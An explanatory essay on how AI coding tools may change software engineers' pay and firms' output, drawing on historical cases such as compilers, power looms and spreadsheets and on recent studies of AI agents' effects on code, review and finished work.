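They concede that the number of accounting clerks might instead have fallen because firms had all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming d is greater than 1. But clerks' wages rose by 39%, whereas they should have fallen along with employment if weak demand had been the only cause.

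Their account fits into the pay formula. Suppose that, at any given rate of pay, a tool multiplies the number of people able and willing to do the job by L. Then:

w = (A^(d−1) / L)^(1/(d+s))

The table gives the change in pay when output doubles and s is 1.

| | Half as many people can do the job (L = 0.5) | The same number (L = 1) | Twice as many (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | +26% | −21% | −50% |
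| d = 1 | +41% | unchanged | −29% |
| d = 2 | +59% | +26% | unchanged |

Engineers can therefore gain nothing when customers buy much more software, if the tool also lets many more people do their work. Those whose skills have become scarcer can gain even where customers buy little more. The gains in the left-hand column go only to engineers who still qualify for the work.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect the same coding assistant to raise senior engineers' pay and lower junior engineers' starting pay. The assistant takes over a senior engineer's easy work, such as standard code and routine debugging, and leaves architecture and complex problems. But for a junior engineer, writing code that works is the expert task. They expect that junior employment may still grow as people come in who know what they want to build but have little technical training.

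Some early evidence is consistent with this. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job postings in 39 countries, which found that after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

Software has fewer barriers to newcomers than many other well-paid professions. *AI and jobs* notes that regulation as well as technology can determine how much expertise a job requires. AI that diagnoses illness doesn't let a nurse practise as a doctor unless the law changes, but in most countries anyone may write software for a living, so if a tool lets more people do an engineer's work, employers can hire them at once.

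The barrier between programming languages already seems to be falling. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they began using Claude Code. Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that edits and runs programs. In the month of first use, the number of languages a developer worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9 before. When Quispe and Xu left out code that Claude had helped to write, about two thirds of the increase remained. The agent may not have caused all of the increase, because some developers probably started using it when they took on a project in an unfamiliar language.

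If that barrier keeps falling, knowing a rare language should earn a smaller premium, because employers can also hire engineers who have never worked in it. The total number of engineers is the same, though, so engineers who can now take those jobs may gain some of what the specialists lose.

### When a tool narrows or widens the gap

Suppose building a feature involves design and coding, and Ann needs 8 hours per feature while Ben needs 24. A tool then does all the coding.

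If Ann finishes a task in 8 hours and Ben in 24, the effect of a tool that writes the code depends on where Ben lost time. If both needed 4 hours for the writing, Ann has 4 hours of work left and Ben has 20, so she is now five times as fast instead of three. If both needed 4 hours for the design, and Ben was slower only at writing, they now take 4 hours each. A tool widens the gap when it takes over work that engineers do equally fast, and narrows it when it takes over work that some do faster than others.

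These changes also affect pay through the price. Suppose Ann earned $300,000 and Ben $100,000, in line with their output, the number of engineers is fixed, and d is 1, so customers still spend $400,000 in total. If the tool doubles Ann's output and multiplies Ben's by six, they become equally fast and each earns $200,000. Ann's pay falls by a third because Ben's extra output brings the price down. If the tool instead makes her five times as fast as Ben, she earns $333,000 and he earns $67,000, even though he also finishes each feature sooner than before.

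Strong engineers regain some of their advantage because they can check the tool's code faster. The tool would make Ann and Ben equally fast if its code needed no checking. But if Ann needs 1 hour to check it and Ben needs 4, she is 1.6 times as fast as he is overall.

This may explain why different kinds of AI could favour different people. Experiments with tools that suggest code or answer questions tend to find the largest gains among less experienced workers, who lack the knowledge the tool provides. Quispe and Xu contrast those findings with a model by Ide and Talamàs, in which AI that works on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists benefits the least knowledgeable. An engineer who hands a whole task to an agent still has to specify it and judge the result, and engineers probably differ a great deal in those skills.

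Because employers pay mostly by level, changes of this kind are more likely to alter the difference in pay between junior and senior engineers than between two colleagues on the same level. If firms hire fewer juniors because a tool does their work, fewer people will have the experience to become seniors in ten years, and senior pay could rise further. Autor and Thompson expect new ways of training people, such as apprenticeships, to make up the shortage eventually, since firms can't all rely on others to do the training.

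## How were the gains from earlier tools and inventions shared?

Customers got most of the gain from earlier tools, through lower prices. Workers also gained where demand grew fast and rival employers valued the new skills, but in cotton weaving those gains took decades, and many people who had worked the old way lost their trade. When a single firm invents something valuable, its owners and longer-serving staff get most of the gain that the firm keeps.

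### Compilers

Until the late 1950s most programmers wrote machine instructions, or a notation close to them. In 1957 IBM released a compiler for Fortran, a new high-level language. A compiler is a program that translates such a language into machine instructions, so one line of code can become twenty instructions.

John Backus, who led the Fortran project, justified it by the cost of programming. Programmers cost a computing centre at least as much as the computer did, and the computer spent a quarter to a half of its time on debugging. In 1957 his team described an early trial in which a programmer, after a one-day course, wrote a job in 47 Fortran statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions. This took him four hours, and he guessed that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, not counting debugging. So he wrote about a twentieth as many lines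 in perhaps a sixth of the time. The time saving is one man's guess about one job, but it fits the difference between code and features, because much of his work was deciding what to write, which Fortran didn't do for him.

Programmers had reason to worry about their pay, because each could now do the work of several, and scientists could write their own programs without learning how the machine worked. But customers wanted far more programs. The number of Americans who program for a living has grown from a few tens of thousands around 1960 to well over 1.5 million today, and the median developer earns more than twice the median American wage.

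Compilers were only part of the reason for this. Computers became far cheaper over the same decades, and every new computer needed programs, so demand would have grown even if everyone had gone on writing machine instructions. The effect of compilers on pay is even harder to isolate, because programmers were scarce both before and after Fortran. Still, the case shows that a tool can cut coding time to a sixth without shrinking the profession.

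IBM did not charge separately for Fortran. Until 1969 it included most software in the rental price of its computers, so it gained from Fortran by renting out more machines. Other manufacturers soon wrote Fortran compilers, and in 1966 the industry agreed on an American standard for the language. This weakened IBM's hold on its customers. It also helped programmers, because someone who had learned Fortran on one company's computer could now use it at an employer with another make. Weavers had to wait much longer before they could take their skills from one employer to another.

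### The power loom

In 1902 an American weaver looked after seven or eight powered looms and made over 25 times as much comparable cloth in an hour as a weaver in 1802, who worked a single loom by hand. In *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), the economist James Bessen worked out how much of this increase came from each major invention by modelling how long every task took and how often it stopped the loom.

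The inventions saved only a little more labour than capital when mills first adopted them. Much of the later saving in labour came from what weavers learned on the job. Weavers had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads and spot faults before they spoiled the cloth. A slow weaver with several looms also left one idle while fixing another. On a loom that could weave four yards an hour, a good weaver who kept it running 75% of the time produced three yards an hour, but a beginner might keep it running only 20% of the time and produce 0.8.

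As cotton cloth became cheaper in the nineteenth century, people bought far more of it. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, reports that output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Each yard took about a thirtieth as much labour as before, but the total labour needed more than tripled. Rising incomes and a growing population also increased demand, so these figures alone aren't enough to calculate a price elasticity.

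The growth in jobs didn't last. American mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in such industries since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Employment in steel and car manufacturing also grew for decades and then fell.

His explanation is that people have many uses for cloth and value some much more than others. For example, a customer might pay up to $8 a yard for 5 yards of basic clothing, $3 a yard for another 15 yards of spare clothes, and $1 a yard for 20 yards of curtains and sheets. If weavers earn $1 an hour and their pay is the only cost, the price of a yard in dollars equals the hours it takes to weave.

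| Hours to weave a yard (and price in dollars) | Yards the customer buys | Hours of weaving |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |

Better looms create work for weavers until customers have spare clothes. After that they destroy work, because additional clothes are worth less to customers, who eventually have no use for more. The same tool can therefore help one generation of weavers and hurt another. Nobody can tell from this pattern where software now stands, since the timing varies by industry. Employment in car manufacturing peaked almost a century after employment in textiles.

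From 1810 to 2011, output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold, and the price after inflation fell by a factor of roughly 1,000. Neither weavers nor mill owners can therefore have kept more than a very small share of the gain.

Weavers' pay did eventually rise, but it lagged far behind their output. American mills introduced the power loom in 1814. According to *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), factory wages then stagnated for decades, but rose sharply once skills and training became standard. In the late nineteenth century, weavers' pay grew much faster than other workers' pay.

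The delay makes sense if a weaver's skill was at first useful mainly to her own mill. Suppose the mill earns 5 cents for each yard she weaves, and she weaves three yards an hour, so her work brings in 15 cents an hour. If the looms at the next mill work differently, she would start there as a beginner, weaving 0.8 yards an hour, and that mill could offer her at most 4 cents. Her employer can keep her for little more than that. Once both mills use similar looms and train people in similar ways, the other mill can offer her up to 15 cents, nearly four times as much, even though she weaves no faster than before.

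The mills also had little reason to train people who would soon leave. In Lowell, Massachusetts, an early centre of the American cotton industry, the weavers were at first mostly literate young women from farms who came for a short time. In 1842 the mills began giving each weaver three looms instead of two. *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) shows that the mills then hired more local people, including Irish immigrants and people who couldn't read. Literate workers learned the new technology faster, but locals stayed longer, which made them worth training. Before 1842, giving weavers a third loom would have lost the mills money.

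Using records of individual weavers, Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, found that mechanisation eliminated some skills but raised the reward for those that remained, and that weavers' wages eventually rose while inequality fell. This challenges the common criticism that factory machinery turned skilled workers into unskilled ones. Bessen may give standard skills too much credit for when weavers' wages rose, since wages in many trades rose as the country grew richer. The comparison with other workers makes general growth a less likely explanation, but unions or a shortage of labour in the mill towns could also have helped weavers in particular.

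In Britain, spinning machines first made yarn cheap, which raised the demand for weavers. The number of hand-loom weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to a peak of 240,000 in 1820. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) describes how, within a few decades, a smaller number of lower-paid power-loom workers displaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid weavers. Wages took longer than a working lifetime to rise, so a weaver who was 30 in 1820 bought the cheaper cloth, like everyone else, but probably never earned the higher pay.

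### The spreadsheet

In 1979 Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet for personal computers. Before that, an accountant who changed one figure in a budget had to recalculate by hand all the totals that depended on it. VisiCalc recalculated them in seconds.

Bookkeepers had spent much of their time on such calculations, and their numbers fell. In 2015 the American radio programme Planet Money counted about 400,000 fewer bookkeeping and accounting clerks than in 1980, but about 600,000 more accountants. Trying out a different interest rate or sales forecast now took almost no effort, so managers asked for many more versions of each plan and needed people to set up and interpret them. Financial analysts did well for the same reason.

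The clerks who remained also earned more, in Autor and Thompson's data, because they kept the harder part of the job. But accountancy usually requires a degree, so a bookkeeper who lost a job in 1985 could not simply take one of the new accounting jobs. The spreadsheet was also only one cause of these changes. Payroll and billing programs replaced clerks too, and a growing economy with complicated tax laws needed more accountants anyway.

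The makers of spreadsheets probably kept very little of the gain. Bricklin and Frankston, who created VisiCalc, did not patent the idea. Lotus 1-2-3 overtook VisiCalc in 1983 at a price of $495, a small fraction of an accountant's annual salary, and Lotus bought their company two years later. Microsoft's Excel then overtook Lotus. Each firm competed with a rival selling a similar product, so none could charge close to what a spreadsheet was worth to its users.

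Bessen makes a similar argument about jobs using the cash machine, with clearer figures. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers in an average American urban bank branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas to compete for customers. Together these figures imply 7% fewer urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), so the new branches nearly made up for the loss. Nationally, the number of tellers did not fall as cash machines spread. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time selling financial services. Since about 2010 teller jobs, like the weavers' jobs before them, have fallen sharply, as customers have moved to banking by phone and banks have closed branches.

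### The office computer

Economists had much better data on pay by the time computers reached ordinary offices. In 1993 Alan Krueger used American surveys from 1984 and 1989 to compare people who used a computer at work with similar people who didn't. The users earned 10 to 15% more. Since educated people were more likely to use computers, he calculated that the spread of computers could explain a third to a half of the 1980s increase in the pay advantage of educated workers.

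The comparison shows that computer users earned more, but not that computers were the reason. If a firm pays its managers $60,000 and its clerks $40,000, and gives computers only to the managers, its computer users earn 50% more than its other staff even though nobody's pay has changed. Krueger adjusted for education, experience and much else that a survey records, but employers may give computers first to workers with qualities that they can see and surveys don't record, such as being reliable or quick to learn.

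In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), DiNardo and Pischke applied the same method to three large German surveys and found a premium for computer use very similar to the American one. But people who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils at work also earned a good deal more than people who didn't, as did people who worked sitting down. Pencils and chairs surely don't raise pay that much. More likely, they go with desk jobs, which pay better for other reasons, and the same may be true of computers.

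*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* reopened the argument with a later wave of the same German survey, in which the pencil effect had disappeared. This doesn't show that Krueger's estimate for the 1980s was correct. Once office workers write on computers, pencil use may no longer distinguish desk jobs from other jobs, and computer use may distinguish them even better than before.

Even if we could measure perfectly how much extra a tool's users earn, we would learn little about who gains from the tool. That premium depends on how scarce the ability to use the tool is. Pencils are very useful, but employers don't pay extra for someone who can use one, because almost anyone can. The premium can fall to zero while the tool still makes everyone more productive, and the gain then goes to customers, to employers, or to all workers through generally higher pay.

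Bessen sorted American occupations into five broad groups and found that, between 1982 and 2012, employment grew faster than average in the three that used computers most. Job growth elsewhere offset the 5 million jobs lost in manufacturing. But pay in the office and health care groups grew much faster for the top 10% than for the median worker.

### How much innovators keep

Case studies can't show how large each party's share was. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated innovators' share of the gains in the American economy outside farming. Schumpeterian profits are the profits a firm makes from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with changes in prices and profits, since profits would rise along with productivity if innovators kept the gains, and prices would fall relative to wages if competition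 passed them on.

In a 2004 paper, William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value that new technology created for society between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that they start with about 7% of the value, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals imitate them.

A short calculation from these two numbers gives about 2.2%. It uses the initial share k, the yearly shrinkage f, and the rate r at which people discount future income.

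1. An innovation worth V a year for ever is worth V/r today.
2. The innovator receives kV in the first year and a little less each year after that, which is worth kV/(r + f) today.
3. The innovator's share of the total is therefore k × r/(r + f).

With k at 7%, f at 20% and the discount rate r at 9%, the innovator's share is 2.2%. With r at 4%, it is only 1.2%, because a lower discount rate gives more weight to distant years, when the innovator earns almost nothing.

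The estimate is an average over everything that raised productivity, including better management and ideas that nobody owned, so a firm with a strong patent or a product that customers find hard to leave will keep more than the average. The data also end in 2001, before a few software companies became some of the most profitable businesses in history. The estimate counts only profits, so an engineer's higher salary at an innovating company appears as a cost. Most of the customers who receive the other 98% are also workers, and their wages buy more as a result.

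### How firms share a patent's value

Patents let economists see what happens to pay when one firm gets an advantage that its rivals cannot legally copy. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) linked American patent applications from about 2001 to 2011 with the tax records of the firms and their workers. It covered firms applying for the first time, which typically had 17 workers. Within each field of technology and year, it compared firms whose application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose application it initially rejected. The two groups had followed similar trends before the decision, so the decision probably caused the differences that followed.

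For the four fifths of applications with lower predicted value, the patent decision made no detectable difference to the firm or its workers. In the top fifth, firms with an allowed patent grew by about 22% and also did better per worker.

| Effect of an allowed, valuable patent | Change per worker per year |
|---|---|
| Pay plus profit (before interest, tax and depreciation) | +$12,400 |
| Profit alone | +$9,100 |
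| Average pay | +$3,700 |
| Pay of staff who had been there since the application | +$7,800 |
| Starting pay of new recruits | no detectable change |

Workers as a whole got about 29 cents of each extra dollar, and staff who had been at the firm since the year of the patent application got 61 cents. Longer-serving staff who had never been named as inventors on a patent application got 48 cents. Most of the money went to people in the top half of the firm's pay scale, especially men and company officers.

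Kline and colleagues explain this by how hard people are to replace. They estimate that losing an experienced worker costs such a firm about as much as a new recruit earns in a year, so it raises experienced workers' pay to keep them but has no such reason to raise newcomers' pay. The people whose pay rose most also became more likely to stay, which fits this explanation. People who left gained little, so the raises probably didn't reflect a better reputation with other employers.

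The shares are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the average pay rise runs from about $600 to $6,700. Some of the people counted as workers are officers or owners who draw a salary. The firms are also small and new to patenting, so a large software company may share its gains differently, and perhaps share less.

Kline and colleagues used patent decisions to estimate that pay rises by 3.5% when a firm's surplus rises by 10%, compared with the 0.5% to 1.5% that Card and colleagues found typical. They also got smaller figures when they used ordinary fluctuations in a firm's results instead. Those fluctuations include measurement errors and market-wide shifts, which firms may have little reason to share. Staff seem to get a larger share of a large, lasting gain specific to their firm than of the gains from a good year.

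If the engineer whose employer gains $130,000 from a tool received 29% of that gain, the raise would be about $38,000. But a patent keeps rivals out for years, while any rival can buy a coding tool, so 29% is a better guide to raises at companies with a protected product than at companies that have merely bought a good tool.

### What the inventor gets

Engineers who invent something might expect to do better than their colleagues. In *On the Returns to Invention within Firms*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2018) used pay and patent records from 1988 to 2012 to follow Finnish men in private firms before and after their firm applied for a patent. They matched each man with a similar one who had never invented anything or worked with an inventor in the year of a patent application. They matched on age, education, region, firm size and score on an intelligence test from military service.

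After the application, inventors earned about 5% more, white-collar colleagues and factory workers about 2% more, and owners who held at least half of the firm about 28% more. Multiplying these gains by how many people of each kind the firms employed, and by what they earned beforehand, gives the split of the total rise in the firm's pay:

- owners 44.6%;
- factory workers 25.7%;
- white-collar workers 21.8%;
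- inventors 7.9%.

Inventors get little of the total partly because there are so few of them, although an individual inventor gains more than an individual colleague. One inventor on €60,000 gains €3,000 from a 5% rise, while 30 factory workers on €30,000 gain €690 each from a 2.3% rise, or €20,700 between them.

The owners' share is the least reliable number. When Aghion and colleagues leave out firms with no record of their number of employees, which are mostly small, the owners' gain falls to 13% and is no longer statistically significant. Recalculating the split with that figure would cut the owners' share to about 27% and raise the inventors' to about 10%. The study covers only men born from 1961 onwards, and it divides up only the rise in pay, which leaves out profits kept in the firm. Firms that file patents may have been growing faster anyway, although the matching and the data from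 before the application partly account for that.

Combining the American figures gives a rough idea of scale, though they describe different sets of firms. By Nordhaus's estimate, the innovating firm keeps about $22 of extra profit from every $1,000 of value an innovation creates. If staff get 29 cents for every 71 cents that go to the owners, as in the patent study, the whole staff share about $9. An engineer at that firm may easily gain more as a customer of other people's inventions than from the firm's own.

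### Skills that keep changing

Graphic designers are probably a closer match for software engineers than weavers are, because their tools kept changing. They worked in print until the internet created demand for web designers, and then smartphones created demand for mobile designers. By Bessen's account, the median designer's pay stayed flat for 30 years, while the top 10% earned six-figure salaries or high hourly rates. Design schools mostly kept teaching print. Employers had little reason to train people who might leave, and skills learned in one job were often no use in another. The best designers taught themselves and built reputations that employers could check.

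Other economists doubt that skills were scarce. Gary Burtless of the Brookings Institution argued that an employer who can't fill a job should offer more money, so flat median pay means there is no shortage. Bessen replied that the median worker doesn't have the scarce skills, so a shortage would raise pay only for those who do. The widening gap between the top 10% and the median fits his view, but it would also fit Rosen's theory.

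Software engineers have been able to take their skills to a new employer more easily than designers, because many employers use the same programming languages and free code libraries. Skill with an AI coding tool on general sale is even easier to transfer, because the next employer can buy the same tool. But a skill that is easy to learn as well as easy to transfer will not earn extra pay.

Skills and markets can also adjust faster than they did in the mills. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that in the 1990s a few companies at the frontier invested heavily and took the early gains, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages followed. AI may not keep to that timetable. If it does, an engineer might wait a few years for a raise, but the wait could last most of a career if pay takes as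 long to catch up as it did for the first power-loom weavers.

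## How much more software do firms get from engineers who use AI?

Firms get more software from engineers who use AI, but the gain is much smaller than the increase in code. In the largest study so far, companies that adopted AI agents submitted about 36% more code changes but finished only about 14% more tasks. Code that never becomes part of a working product earns nothing, so the surplus depends on the increase in finished tasks.

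Researchers count code at several stages. A commit is a set of changes that an engineer saves. A pull request is a larger set that an engineer submits for colleagues to review before it joins the main program. Among AI tools, an assistant suggests code or answers questions, while an agent takes on a whole task, edits the files, runs the program and corrects its own errors.

### Trials with individual engineers

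The first trials of AI assistants had encouraging results. In 2023 Sida Peng and co-authors found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as people type, finished a set task in 56% less time. Cui and co-authors then ran field experiments inside companies, where access to an assistant raised output by 26% on average. Quispe and Xu report that engineers who had joined recently gained the most.

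Everyday use of AI seemed to have a smaller effect. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 80 million commits. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions in the United States, but that level of use was associated with only 2.4% more commits per developer.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask engineers how much time they save.

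In August 2025 METR began repeating the study with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to save 18% of the time for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR published these figures in February 2026 and warned against relying on them.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which one participant compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some declined to join a study that would forbid AI for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which it was forbidden.

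Refusals of this kind hide the largest gains. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to 2 hours each but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 40 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the other five tasks, the trial will find no saving.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and no trial of the same quality has replaced it.

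### From code to finished work

Even a perfect trial of individual engineers would not show how much more software their employer gets. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracks work through to completion, using records from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, 700,000 workers and about 300 million events, such as commits, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

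Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Researchers can therefore compare firms that have adopted it with firms that haven't yet, using a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts an agent in June and its pull requests rise from 100 to 135 a week by September, while those at a firm that hasn't adopted yet rise from 100 to 110. The estimated effect of the agent is the difference, 25 pull requests a week. This estimate is valid only if pull requests at both firms would otherwise have grown at the same pace, which is plausible if these delays decided the timing, but less so if firms buy agents when they are about to expand.

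Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which are tasks that a team has completed and put into use, and completed epics, which are whole projects or features. They updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table shows how much each measure rose after a firm adopted AI.

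| | Assistants, data to March 2026 | Agents, data to March 2026 | Agents, data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% | +44% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | small, not significant | small, not significant | +13.7% (borderline) |

Using data through March, Chen and Stratton could rule out that agents raised finished work by more than 12%. Five months later, their best estimate was 13.7%. The set of firms had also changed, but the most likely reason for the higher estimate is that agents improved and engineers used them more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

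Counting issues would understate the gain if engineers with AI took on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked for this by predicting how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time didn't change. Their estimates may still be low for engineers who use agents heavily, because Chen and Stratton compare whole firms, and some engineers at a firm that has bought an agent hardly use it.

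The surplus is much smaller if finished work rises less than code does. The engineer in the first section made software worth $300,000 a year, and a $20,000 tool that raised output by 50% created a surplus of $130,000. If finished work rises by 13.7% instead, the extra software sells for $41,100 at the old price and the surplus is $21,100. At 5%, the extra sales would be $15,000, which is less than the tool costs, so there would be no surplus.

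### Fewer engineers for the same software

A firm could also use AI to make the same amount of software with fewer people. Chen and Stratton checked for this in data to March by counting the people who listed each firm as their employer on LinkedIn and the engineers who were active in Jellyfish's records. Neither number changed significantly after firms adopted agents.

The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. At a firm with 200 engineers, a loss of 27 would be within that limit. The method also can't detect a change that affects all firms alike. If adopters and non-adopters cut graduate hiring equally in 2025 because they expected AI to improve, the difference between them would be zero.

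Some companies have said that AI allowed them to cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined such claims in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* and concluded that AI was mostly an excuse. When Block, a payments company, dismissed 4,000 people in February 2026, its founder credited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. Its cuts included 150 jobs of many kinds in one division, whereas cuts due to AI should have fallen on programmers across the company.

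Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms may have reasons not to tick the box, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI would reduce employment mainly through slower hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

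### Why faster coding speeds up the whole so little

Writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it takes 100 days to get from an idea to a release, of which coding takes 30. A tool that doubles the speed of coding saves 15 days, so the whole takes 85 days, or 15% less. In general, if coding takes a share c of the time and a tool makes it k times as fast, then:

new time = old time × (1 − c + c/k)

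With c at 30%, even a tool that wrote code instantly would leave 70 days of other work. Those other steps are the bottleneck.

The other steps can also get slower. According to Woodruff's account of the November version, the time between submitting a pull request and getting it approved rose by 56.1% after firms adopted agents. If review took 20 of the 100 days, it would now take 31, and the total would be 96 days instead of 85. The table shows this example.

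| Days spent on | Before | Coding twice as fast | Coding twice as fast, review 56% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding, design, testing and release | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Coding | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 96 |

Engineers can work on something else while a change waits for approval, so shortening the wait doesn't necessarily raise output. If the table showed hours of work instead of days, and everyone could do every job, the team would finish 18% more features when coding doubled in speed (100/85) and 4% more once review slowed down.

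Review slows down because there is more code and its quality is lower. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers sent back a larger share of changes and wrote more comments on them. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. In the November version, time spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, and time spent on review rose by 43.4%.

This can't go on indefinitely, because not everyone can review everything. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. If only two people understand the billing system and both are already busy, an agent that writes billing code ten times as fast only lengthens their review queue. A new hire won't shorten the queue until they have learned the system.

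The extra work isn't wasted if reviewers are catching mistakes. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams now approve AI code with little scrutiny. He withdrew the claim after reading the new version, because reviews had become longer and reported bugs per developer hadn't changed significantly. He still suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more careful than most.

### Forty-five times as much code

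Some companies report much larger gains. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to Infobae's report on the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

A gain of 45 times in code can come with a modest gain in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

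| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With AI, developers produced seventeen times as much code but only 30% more releases. A release is a version of a program that its makers publish, and releases differ in size, so the last row may miss some improvement. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that agents working alone can't release software themselves, so the row also leaves out any help from them. Developers may also adopt a tool at the start of a busy project, when their output could rise anyway, although Demirer and colleagues found no similar jump when developers adopted tools without AI.

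They summarise the pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Their estimate for AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which is low. To see what this implies, suppose that software depends equally on code and on human work such as review, that the human work stays the same, and that AI multiplies the code by x. With an elasticity of 0.25:

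software = (½ × x^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code gives 21% more software, and 17 times the code, or an unlimited amount, gives 26% more. The equal weights are only for illustration, and Demirer and colleagues' own model has several stages, but any elasticity below 1 caps the gain from more code until something also eases the limit on people's work.

Lines of code are a poor measure of value for other reasons too. An agent may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 100, and much of the rest of its code may be tests or experiments that the engineer throws away. People also can't read code as fast as agents write it. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now submits 4,500, a colleague who can check 300 lines an hour needs 15 hours to read one day's work, so people must be skipping most of it or leaving it to software.

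A firm usually builds its best ideas first, so each additional finished feature is worth less than the last. Suppose a firm has ten ideas, worth $100,000, $90,000 and so on down to $10,000. With time to build three, it earns $270,000. With time to build nine, it earns $540,000, so three times the output brings in twice the revenue. Daniotti and colleagues valued AI coding in the United States at $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year by multiplying the 2.4% rise in commits by the $400 billion to $600 billion that employers pay for coding work. They acknowledge that they didn't account for any fall in the value of code as its supply grows.

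App stores provide the clearest sign that extra software may be worth little. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in Apple's and Google's stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, fastest in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them get almost no users. Either the additional apps are bad, or people take time to discover them. This hints that customers may not want much more software when it gets cheaper, which would be bad for engineers' pay. It is only a hint, because most engineers write software for businesses, which the app stores don't cover.

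### Can AI do the rest of the job?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to last. They describe software development as a sandwich, in which the outer layers are deciding what to build and delivering it, and the filling is execution. AI compresses the execution, but they think better models alone will not automate the outer layers. They say chief executives are especially likely to miss this, because they can build a prototype with AI in an afternoon and never see the 90% of the work that turns it into a product.

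Their argument is strongest for deciding what to build. An agent that builds whatever it is asked to doesn't help a firm that asks for the wrong thing, and the unused apps suggest many people are now asking for the wrong things. The argument is weaker for delivery, because review is a large part of that work and some firms are already handing review to AI.

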